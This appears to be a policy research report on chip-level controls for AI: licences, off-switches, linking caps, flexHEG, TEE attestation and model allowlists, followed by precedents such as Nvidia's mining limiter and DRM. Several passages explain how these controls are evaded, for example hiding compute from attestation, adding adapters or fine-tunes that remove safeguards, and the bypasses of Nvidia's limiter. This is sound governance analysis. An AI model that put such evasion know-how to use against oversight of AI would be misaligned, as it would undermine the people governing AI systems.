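The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. To disable the chip, the authority only has to stop issuing licences. The owner can carry the numbers and licences on a storage device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

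A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget is tight, because designers would have to add protection against attackers who read secrets from the chip's power use or disturb the chip with voltage spikes. But even blocks five times as large would take up only about 2.5 per cent of the chip, so the extra design work may be a bigger obstacle than the space.

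To unlock a chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, for example by a secret project with a billion dollars. Ansari similarly argues that even a state can't economically edit thousands of chips one by one. That argument is weaker for 16 chips, but if each had thousands of blocks, unlocking them would still take tens of thousands of delicate edits, far more than an ordinary company could make.

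The company wouldn't need to attack anything if it could get a licence. Petrie leaves open who would issue licences and on what grounds. A licence specifies a chip or a random number and an amount of work, but not which model the chip may run. Presumably a company that bought its chips legally would receive one, and a thief or smuggler would not. Licensing would therefore help a lot with the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China, but much less with a private owner who bought chips lawfully. The authority could make renewal depend on an inspection, but inspectors would then have to visit every company with a couple of servers.

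A licence's effect also depends on what the chip does when it expires. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its computing performance. That would ruin a training run, but the 16 chips serving K3 used only about 0.2 per cent of their arithmetic capacity. If the restriction applied only to arithmetic, the company might keep much of its output, though converting K3's compressed weights would slow down. Cutting memory transfers to 1 per cent as well would reduce output from 147 tokens a second to one or two. Petrie's blocks would stop inference as well as training, because they halt the chip.

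### Caps on linking chips

Large training runs need many chips with fast connections, so a chip could be designed to block fast connections to chips outside an authorised group. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, and they exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with everything else. In the "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and a regulator can change how many chips each one may connect to. Both limits would remain in force after the chips were moved, unlike bandwidth limits that inspectors might put on a data centre's cables.

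A US government request for comments raised the idea of limiting traffic outside the pod to 1 GB per second. Suppose each of the company's two servers counted as a pod and held half of K3's layers. For every token, the first server would have to send the second an intermediate result, perhaps 10,000 numbers of two bytes each. At 147 tokens a second this comes to

147 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 3 MB per second

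That is about 0.3 per cent of the limit. The newer B300s wouldn't need the link, because eight of them can hold K3 in one server. Fine-tuning Inkling also fits in one server of eight H200s. A regulator would have to break up standard servers to interfere with either, which would affect almost every customer.

Caps are also hard to use in large clusters. Chips fail regularly, and they are hard to replace when the set is fixed. An attacker who unlocked a few devices could also use them to connect pods, so caps might be easier to defeat than a lock on every chip.

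### Flexible guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It places a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, and seals both in an enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data passing to and from the chip. It could report how much computing a training run used or which data went into it, and could block work that broke a rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can burn out fuses to disable the chip permanently. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components so that every government can examine them.

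Only this mechanism, of the five, could respond to what the company runs. In principle, the guarantee processor could compare the weights loaded onto the chip with a list of approved models and block an altered copy of Inkling. This check would have to run on every chip the company owned, because an H200 without the enclosure would still run the altered copy.

Petrie and the other designers are confident that some variant is technically feasible. They also expect early versions to compromise on security and the sophistication of the rules, and say that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published a figure for how much the extra processor would slow the chip. The enclosure must let out the chip's considerable heat and almost never raise a false alarm. If each enclosure had one false alarm in ten years, an operator with 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

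### What engineers could build, and how soon

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Near-term mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. The table lists these ratings alongside the mechanisms' likely effects on the company, assuming it bought its chips legally.

| Mechanism | What it reports or restricts | Effect on the company's 16 chips | Ansari's rating |
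|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | None | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
| Usage metering | How much work a chip has done | Far below any practical threshold | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Whether the owner may use the chip | None unless the authority refuses renewal | Requires R&D |
| On-chip linking caps | How many chips can work together at high speed | None at the size of a normal server | Speculative |
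| FlexHEG | Potentially what the chip computes | Could block an unapproved model | Requires R&D |

Current chips contain some of the parts that built-in controls would need. An H100 has secret keys fused in at the factory, a start-up check that accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, and circuits that encrypt its traffic with the rest of the server. Nvidia added these to protect cloud customers who share machines. Ansari, citing RAND's analysis, notes that they don't protect the chip from an owner who attacks it physically.

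Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread. If development began in December 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder for governments to impose the design on every manufacturer.

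Companies keep buying chips without these functions. None of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted has an embedded off-switch or a guarantee processor. Frontier developers replace their hardware often, so new mechanisms would reach them first, but someone who only wants to run an already public model can keep using an old H200.

O'Gara and colleagues value mechanisms that manufacturers can add to chips already sold, such as location checks, which need only new firmware. But an owner with something to hide has no reason to install the firmware unless the seller or the law can compel it. These proposals don't cover gaming cards, which can run a model with 32 billion parameters.

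### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

US legislation on these controls has so far concerned chip location. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

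Faisal says the Act would require either location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sold abroad, under rules set by the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the committee passed in March. That version gives the department a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose the method, so it could choose periodic audits instead of location pings. Rehman, who has no legal experience, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable audit. The department could demand stronger mechanisms later, but Rehman calculates that these might take about four years to arrive.

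Industry statements conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but what Nvidia did next supports his account.

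On November 30, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips must use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Department audits use the software's records and that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. The software combines data from the servers with measurements of signal delay, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

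Nvidia did not give a start date or a list of chip models. Voltgrid News relays a report that the signed attestation the software relies on works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, two recent generations of Nvidia chips. Researchers have demonstrated location checks on the older H100, so the restriction may not be permanent.

Neither measure would affect the company's use of K3. The Act covers exported chips, so it wouldn't apply to a company in the US that bought its chips there. A foreign company could comply with the Act and still run any model. Nvidia's requirement applies to firms that rent out chips, and this company uses its own.

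### Security holes, lost sales and the power to disable chips

Nvidia has objected most strongly to off-switches. In August 2025 it argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Supporters of the Act reply that a location ping is a documented function and gives nobody access to the chip's work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, adds that the Act forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring one.

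The reply works for location checks, but an off-switch does create a new target. Petrie's public-key design stores no secret on the chip, so attackers would target the authority's signing keys instead. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. Licences that last for days would let owners keep using their chips through a short network failure.

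The second worry, held by chip companies, is that foreign customers will avoid hardware that an American agency can track. Three firms that develop tracking technology, and would profit from the requirement, told Congress in a letter that they expect reliable checks to speed up export approvals and open new markets. NBC reported the letter, and Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) relayed the report. O'Gara and colleagues, who lack that financial interest, similarly argue that if the US could see where chips went, it might not need to extend export controls to countries that smugglers pass through. Buyers could reasonably accept a location check on those terms, but an off-switch under foreign control is a much larger concession, and it would give China and others another reason to build their own chips.

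Ansari regards this concentration of power as a political problem that better engineering can't remove. The International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and can't shut down a reactor remotely, whereas a licensing authority could shut down a country's AI chips by not issuing licences. The flexHEG designers propose that several governments approve licences together. Any one government could then stop everybody's chips if approval must be unanimous, and a majority could switch off the other countries' chips if a majority is enough. Ansari rates joint control as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a government fails to respond.

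An agreement on frontier training could limit the danger by exempting small owners from licensing. To cover a company with 16 chips, however, the authority would have to license nearly every AI chip in the world. It would also need another way to learn which model each chip was running.

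## Chips that run only approved models

A chip could show which model it runs by hashing the weights as they load and signing the result. A regulator could then check the hash against an allowlist of approved models, and running any other model would be a violation. In the strictest version, the chip itself would check the list and refuse to run any model that wasn't on it. This could stop the company with 16 H200s from using its altered copy of Inkling, which location checks, meters and licences can't do. Companies already sell the hashing and signing, mostly to customers who want privacy, but general-purpose AI chips that refuse to run unapproved models have only been proposed.

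### How a chip proves what it loaded

The signature comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that isolates a program from whoever operates the machine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the technology and how far a treaty could rely on it. On a server with Nvidia chips, remote attestation can work roughly like this:

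1. The main processor starts up in stages. It hashes the code for each stage before running it and adds the hash to a record that later software can't rewrite.
2. The processor opens a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. It encrypts this machine's memory so that the operator's other software can't read it.
3. Each GPU generates a signing key as it starts and certifies that key with a permanent one built into the chip.
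4. A program inside the virtual machine checks the GPUs' certificates and hashes the model's files. It loads the model only if the hashes match the ones it expects.
5. A distant verifier sends a random number. The processor signs the number together with its record, and the verifier checks the signature against the chip makers' certificates. The random number stops the operator from sending an old report.

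*EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the GPU's signature shows the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU with its confidential mode switched on. The signature doesn't cover the weights. Ordinary software checks those, and the verifier can rely on the result because the processor has measured that software. In the service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the measured software includes the hashes of one model's files, which are in effect an allowlist with one entry, and vLLM can't load the model unless the downloaded files match.

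Hashing even a very large model is quick. At 10 GB per second, a server could hash all of K3's files in under three minutes, and it only has to do this at start-up.

The encryption also adds little overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. Protection slowed inference by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. When the software was badly configured, performance fell by 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but *From Models to Services* (2026) also cites a slowdown below 7 per cent for most language-model requests on the older Hopper chips.

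### Proving, withholding keys and refusing

Proving what ran is the least restrictive use of attestation. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have all published designs for private AI services in which a customer's device checks the server's signed report before sending any data. The Canadian company Cohere joined them in September 2026. It says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read conversations on its service. It plans to publish the software so that auditors can check this, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

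The largest providers are further behind. *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not offer inference inside a TEE through their main interfaces. It estimated that they could add this in two to three years, because the hardware exists, but would need five to ten years to provide a certificate for every answer that ties it to a particular model and request.

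The company's H200s can already sign reports, but these are useful only if someone can demand them, and the company has no reason to turn the feature on. A law requiring reports would face the same obstacles as one requiring location checks.

Withholding decryption keys is stronger, because the model can't run without the owner's consent. The weights arrive encrypted, as Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes. Software in the confidential virtual machine requests the key from a key service by sending signed evidence about the hardware and software. A separate service compares the evidence with known good values, and may have Nvidia or Intel validate the part about their chips. If everything matches, the key goes straight into protected memory.

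On October 21, 2026, Nvidia launched a version of its confidential computing service called Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on other companies' servers while protecting the weights, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system extends the encryption across a whole rack of 72 GPUs. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for small devices, in which the chip would decrypt a model only for the program that the model's developer had approved and would otherwise stop loading it.

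Keys can't control models whose weights are already public, such as K3 and Inkling. An agreement could still use encryption to make future closed models harder to steal, which would slow the growth in the number of models that anyone can run.

Only a chip that refuses to run unapproved models would block the company's altered copy of Inkling. Scher and Thiergart describe one version, "workload approval", in which a chip runs a job only if a verifier has signed it. In 2025 they rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take two to five years. They warned that the verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, and that the restriction could be very hard to secure on existing hardware. They also suggest restricting firmware so that chips could, for example, train only models that an international authority had approved.

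The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposal for protecting frontier models from theft, would require accelerators to check that all code carries a valid signature before running it. It applies to the secure enclaves that hold a developer's weights, where the owner wants the restriction.

The company Taalas goes further and builds the weights of one model into the silicon. Its chips can't load a different model, so they need no allowlist. They produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). But a new model requires a new chip, and Gloria Z thinks fixed weights are too restrictive for an industry that releases models so often.

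### Five hard cases

Suppose every AI chip hashed the weights it loaded and ran only those on a list of approved models. This simple rule gives a bad result in all five cases below.

| What the owner wants to run | What the chip does | Why this is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A quantised copy of an approved model | Refuses it | The copy behaves almost like the original |
| An approved model with a small adapter | Runs it, if the adapter is in a separate file | The adapter may remove the safeguards |
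| A harmless fine-tune | Refuses it | The owner has done nothing dangerous |
| An approved model, with prompts and tools for a harmful purpose | Runs it | The weights are unchanged |
| Scientific software that multiplies matrices | Refuses it, or accepts any program that looks similar | Researchers lose their tools, or the rule is easy to avoid |

Quantised copies are the easiest to approve. If the quantisation program always gives the same result, an authority can repeat the conversion and add the new hash to the approved list. It might still want to test heavily compressed versions, such as the copy of Inkling that keeps only about 74 per cent of the original's accuracy.

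Accepting approximate matches would be less safe. With 16 evenly spaced levels, rounding to four bits can move a weight by about 3 per cent of the range the levels cover, and light fine-tuning may move it by less. A tolerance wide enough for quantisation could therefore let altered models through. Hashing the weights before they are quantised has a similar weakness. Gloria Z warns that if the check comes too early in the loading process, two models with very different properties could share a hash.

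An adapter doesn't change the original weights, so their hash still matches. Programs such as vLLM can attach one after the base model has loaded. The check must cover every file that affects the answers, and the approved program must not accept additions later. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a system that hashes the base model together with its adapter and signs each answer with that hash attached. This would expose an unapproved adapter, but each harmless one would need its own approval.

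A hash also can't show what a fine-tune changed. If a hospital trains Inkling to summarise patients' notes and the company trains it to ignore its safeguards, both resulting models have hashes that aren't on the list. Someone has to test each model to tell them apart. The test could easily cost more than the training, which at Tinker's prices came to between $13 and about $140.

A list of approved models doesn't stop someone from using an approved model for harm. If GLM-5.3 were on the list, a chip would run it for someone turning Firefox security fixes into attacks. *Beyond Training* points out that much of an AI agent's ability comes from its scaffolding, the surrounding program that gives a model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. The scaffolding can run on an ordinary computer, where no AI chip measures it.

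An authority could respond by approving a whole program instead of a set of weights. Gloria Z suggests that the measured software could pass every request through a safety filter before it reaches the model. The filter might make mistakes, but the owner couldn't remove it without changing the hash. For this to work on private hardware, the chip would have to refuse to run the same weights in a program without the filter.

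It is unclear how a chip would tell a language model from scientific software. Weather simulations and language models both use large matrix multiplications, and a file of weights is just a list of numbers. If the chip let unlisted scientific programs run, the company could present Inkling as one of them. If the chip blocked them, every laboratory would need a new signature each time it changed its code. Signing only the basic operations wouldn't help, because anyone could assemble approved multiplications into a language model. The SL5 standard's guidance covers a related problem, in which an attacker combines small permitted operations to smuggle out secrets.

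### Who would approve millions of derived models

Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by the end of 2025, and about half of them had fewer than 200 downloads. Reviewing two million models for one hour each would take about 1,100 person-years.

Many of these models descend from a few originals. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba says its Qwen family of more than 460 open models has over 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own site, with 180 to 210 added each day in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. At 200 a day, spending one working day on each new model would require about 280 full-time staff for Qwen alone. That estimate excludes the backlog of older models and the fine-tunes that companies keep private.

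*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 derivatives. Of the 18 made directly from the original, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes. If this is typical, an authority could approve most first-generation derivatives by repeating the quantisation and would have to test only the rest. Later generations are harder to approve, because people fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original.

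An authority could also start with the most popular models. That would cover most ordinary use but ban hundreds of thousands of obscure models, including many that researchers made for a single experiment. Popularity is also a poor guide to danger, since the company's altered copy of Inkling has only one user.

A blocklist would refuse only known dangerous models, so other models wouldn't have to queue for approval. But changing a single weight gives a model a new hash, so a blocklist of exact hashes would stop only people who hadn't tried to evade it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, favours an allowlist for a different reason. Scher wants to keep chips from running models that can do forbidden AI research, and nobody can yet show reliably that a model lacks an ability.

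The same difficulty makes it hard to decide what belongs on the allowlist. Scher lists several options: filtering the training data, making the model "unlearn" a skill, training it to refuse, and testing what it can do. All of them currently have serious reliability problems. Even if a model passed, somebody could fine-tune it to recover the missing skill, so its approval can't automatically cover versions fine-tuned from it.

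Scher also mentions allowing all models below a certain size. This would exempt most hobbyists and small laboratories, but a chip often holds only part of a model. Each of the 16 H200s running K3 held only about as much data as a complete 200-billion-parameter model stored at four bits. The chips would therefore have to share reliable information about the whole job to apply the limit. Like a compute threshold, the limit would also have to keep falling as small models improved.

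### Four gaps in attestation

Gloria Z argues that commercial TEEs solve only part of a treaty's verification problem. The first gap is incomplete measurement. If the hash covers a program's code but not its settings and start-up options, the operator can use those to change the program's behaviour without changing the report. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's design.

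The record also describes the machine mainly as it was at launch. Someone who later took control of its operating system could swap files that the processor had already measured. Tinfoil reduces this risk by including a configuration file in the measurement and having the first program to run enforce it. Careful engineering can fix many such vulnerabilities, but only after auditors find them.

A signed report also covers only one virtual machine. The software that manages the server could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and run a different model there, while the first still sends accurate reports. A data centre could therefore appear fully occupied with approved work while using some of its capacity for something else.

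Gloria Z takes a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in which 1 per cent of the capacity is unaccounted for:

hidden speed = 10,000 × 0.01 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds

That is 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to about 100. The strict limit on training in MIRI's draft treaty is 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of full speed, the hidden run would take about 290 days. Inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the data centre's capacity to keep a year of hidden computation at full speed below the limit.

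Detecting small jobs would require far greater accuracy. At full speed, the same hidden capacity could do the arithmetic for the fine-tuning job on Inkling in 74 seconds. It could also run six copies of K3.

Attestation therefore needs an independent account of what the chips are doing. Gloria Z suggests combining power and network measurements with timed challenges to the chips and replay of a sample of the work, but considers accounting for all of a data centre's computing a problem with no settled solution.

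The third gap is trust in the chip maker. Anyone who controls Nvidia's, Intel's or AMD's certification keys could, in principle, produce a valid report for any software, even without a chip. China would have to trust that the US government had not obtained those keys, and the US would have the same worry about a Chinese manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also says that protocols based on attestation depend on particular GPUs and don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Gloria Z reports that Google has described TEE support for TPUs in its own private service, so this limit may depend on what each company chooses to offer.

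A treaty could depend less on one company by requiring signatures from keys held by different parties. The maker would also not need to install a secret if chips were identified by physical differences in their hardware. Baker and colleagues propose openly published designs for the security circuits and a method for comparing a scan of a finished chip with its design. They say engineers still have to develop both, and warn that existing insecure chips may need replacing.

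The fourth gap is physical access. Chipmakers have designed TEEs mainly to withstand malicious software, and cloud companies add locked cages and cameras to deter dishonest staff. Under a treaty, the suspected cheater may own the building, employ the guards and have years to study the chips. Researchers have published many successful attacks on commercial TEEs.

Gloria Z thinks years of testing and more open hardware could fix most of the known security flaws, and sees trust in the vendors' keys as the biggest remaining question. *Beyond Training* gives less reason for optimism about treaties. It rated 20 ways to govern AI at the inference stage and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

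These gaps matter less for a cloud company that operates under one country's law. It usually can't forge Nvidia's certificates, it has customers who want the same assurance, and it could lose its business if somebody exposed a false report, so its attestations are already fairly good evidence. The company with 16 H200s is also much weaker than a state, but it controls its own building, and nothing requires it to use the feature.

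### The proposal to make GPUs refuse uncertified models

The 2026 online post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that GPUs load only models that come with a safety certificate. Its author worries that powerful open-weight models will soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks without the monitoring that closed models have. The check would be in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. The author expects that future models would run efficiently only on chips that need a recent version of CUDA.

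The post compares these certificates with the ones websites use to show that a connection is secure. The comparison is weak in two ways. A website's certificate confirms who controls an address and lets a browser encrypt the connection. Both tasks are well defined, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is safe. People also want their browsers to reject false certificates, but a GPU owner who wants to run an altered model has a strong reason to disable the check.

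The author acknowledges that there is no agreed test, and suggests approving only models in the form their developers published. This assumes the developers included reasonable safeguards. Because the rule would also block harmless experiments, the author would apply it only to models above a certain level of danger, such as Anthropic's ASL-3, a category for models that need stronger protection. But the chip would need information about how dangerous an unlisted model was before it could determine whether the rule applied.

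One person who replied recommends building the check into the chip instead of the driver, as Apple does with chips that accept only software it has signed. They add that Nvidia's confidential computing, which they had used for a private conversation with K3 through Tinfoil, already contains much of the necessary technology. Apple's protection has withstood years of attacks, but they cite an expert's warning that Nvidia's has probably had little testing, so skilled attackers might well find a flaw.

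The author has built a prototype using AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE) for processors, because Nvidia's CUDA code is closed. Such a prototype can show that a server is able to check a certificate before loading a model, but not that the server's owner couldn't bypass the check.

The author considers economic incentives and getting the industry to agree bigger obstacles than the engineering. Nvidia would restrict what its customers can do with expensive hardware, and those customers could buy other chips or keep the ones they have. A government could require the check on all new chips, but it would have to persuade the governments of other chip-making countries to do the same.

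### Gatekeeping, surveillance and privacy

Whoever controlled the allowlist would decide which AI models people could use. A chip maker could delay approval for models that compete with its partners', and a government could exclude models that generate criticism of it. Scher warns that, without safeguards, verification methods could aid political repression or suppress legitimate research. An allowlist would be easier to abuse unnoticed than an off-switch, because it would let an authority choose what information and opinions a chip could produce, not just stop the chip.

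Nvidia already has some of this power over the services that use its attestation. Its tools come with licence terms (Nvidia 2026), and its own service can validate evidence about its GPUs. At present, customers who dislike this can leave the confidential mode off. If chips ran only approved models, customers would lose that choice.

Joint approval, which the flexHEG designers propose for licences, would limit the power of any one party. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had signed. This could work for a few large runs a year. But with 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, the parties would have to delegate the decision to a common body or a computer program, and they would again have to settle who controls it.

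Supporters of attestation reply that it can protect privacy better than other kinds of monitoring. Gloria Z argues that an auditor can check how a service handles data without seeing the data. A signed report shows that the service is running its published code, and the auditor can check that this code contains a safety filter and no way to copy conversations. An auditor could use the same method to check that a government isn't using an AI service for surveillance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that can hide users' conversations from the provider and the model's weights from the company that hosts it.

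The argument is convincing for services whose code outsiders can inspect. The main limit, as *From Models to Services* notes, is that customers can't check anything unless the provider gives them access to the attestation. A signed report also doesn't show that the software it describes is trustworthy. An approved program that copied every conversation to the police would still pass attestation.

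Private inference also hides misuse that the host could otherwise notice. The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* tries to solve this by letting software inside the TEE disclose a limited report. In a test, the user and the provider received the same report and the same reasons for it, and the report didn't repeat a secret from the conversation. A user could at least see what the provider had learned, which most monitoring doesn't allow.

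These privacy benefits come from attestation, which proves what a chip ran and doesn't require the chip to refuse any model. If chips run only approved models, the authority that approves them controls which models everyone can use, and encryption doesn't limit how it uses that power. An agreement could therefore require attestation from large cloud services, which would carry much less risk of abuse than a universal allowlist.

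## What the Nvidia mining limiter and copy protection show about locks on hardware

Manufacturers have put locks on other kinds of hardware for decades, and owners have often broken them. The closest precedent for an AI chip that blocks some kinds of work is the limit Nvidia set in 2021 on how fast its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners regained part of the lost speed within six months, and all of it on most cards within 15 months. The lock on one game console, by contrast, held for more than ten years.

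### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, people could earn Ethereum by mining, in which computers raced to find numbers that passed a test and the network paid the winners. Graphics cards were good at this. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. In early 2021, a single RTX 3070 could earn a profit of more than $180 a month, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter*. Gamers struggled to find cards in the shops at the time.

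Wuebbling (2021) announced Nvidia's response in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The driver for the new RTX 3060, the software a computer uses to control the card, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50 per cent. Nvidia would also sell separate processors for miners. The company had commercial reasons too. Mining processors fetched higher prices, and fewer used gaming cards would be resold when mining collapsed, as Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

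Nvidia published few technical details, but Ethereum mining was easy to detect because it consists almost entirely of reading memory at random locations, which games and most other programs don't do. Smith never saw the limiter slow anything else. Before the launch on February 25, Nvidia said that users could not remove the limiter because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another (PC Gamer, *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*).

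Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally removed much of the limiter by releasing a developer driver that lacked the complete code (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage could have been worse, but the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the other checks still worked.

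Nvidia restored the limiter in a later driver but could require that driver only on future cards, according to XDA Developers' *NVIDIA’s new GeForce drivers reinstate Ethereum cryptocurrency mining limit*. From May 2021, it built new RTX 3060s with firmware that rejected older drivers, and it extended the limiter to three more models. Cards that people already owned kept their full speed, as Wuebbling confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

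TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* reports that 80 per cent of the new-generation cards Nvidia shipped between May and July 2021 had the limiter. This figure doesn't show who bought the cards, though TechSpot thought it suggested that most went to gamers. Sales of the mining processors came to $266 million, below the $400 million Nvidia had expected.

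In August 2021 the makers of the mining program NBMiner raised cards with the limiter from 50 per cent of their full hash rate to between 68 and 70 per cent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Another program used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency. Early in 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and threatened to publish it unless the company removed the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reports that Nvidia refused and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees.

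NiceHash, a mining software company, released the full bypass in May 2022. Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's mining rate rose from 77 million to about 108 million hashes per second (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). Two newer cards had a revised limiter that still worked, but NiceHash soon restored 90 per cent of their speed (Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

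The limiter still cost miners something. Suppose someone bought a limited card in late May 2021 and installed each bypass as it appeared. Up to the full bypass, the card's average loss of Ethereum output was roughly

(2.5 months × 50% + 8.5 months × 30%) / 11 months ≈ 35%

By May 2022 mining had become much less profitable. Tom's Hardware put the profit from an RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day, so the card would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself, and prices were already falling. Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. Nvidia removed the limiter in a driver released the next month, which PC Gamer tested and confirmed in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). The limiter may have moved some cards from miners to gamers in 2021, but the collapse in mining profits probably did far more to end the shortage.

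### Films, consoles and phones

Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS, and every licensed player contained a key. In 1999, about three years after the first DVDs went on sale, programmers released software that could decrypt them. One maker of playback software had protected its key poorly, and the encryption was so weak that withdrawing the key would have achieved little.

Blu-ray's designers planned for leaks by letting studios withdraw a player's keys, so that new discs wouldn't work with them. Hackers published keys in early 2007 and the studios withdrew them that spring, but replacement keys were circulating at about the time the new discs reached the shops. The old keys still worked on older discs.

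HDCP, which encrypts video sent through an HDMI cable, had a deeper flaw. Researchers warned in 2001 that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to calculate the master key used to generate all the others. Somebody published the master key in September 2010, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. After that, withdrawing individual keys was pointless because anyone could make new ones.

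Game consoles run only programs that the manufacturer has signed. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 and resisted attack until 2010. For most of that time its owners could install Linux, so hobbyists had less reason to break the lock. Sony withdrew this option in April 2010. By January 2011 hackers had calculated Sony's signing key, which they could do because Sony had made a mistake in how it produced its signatures.

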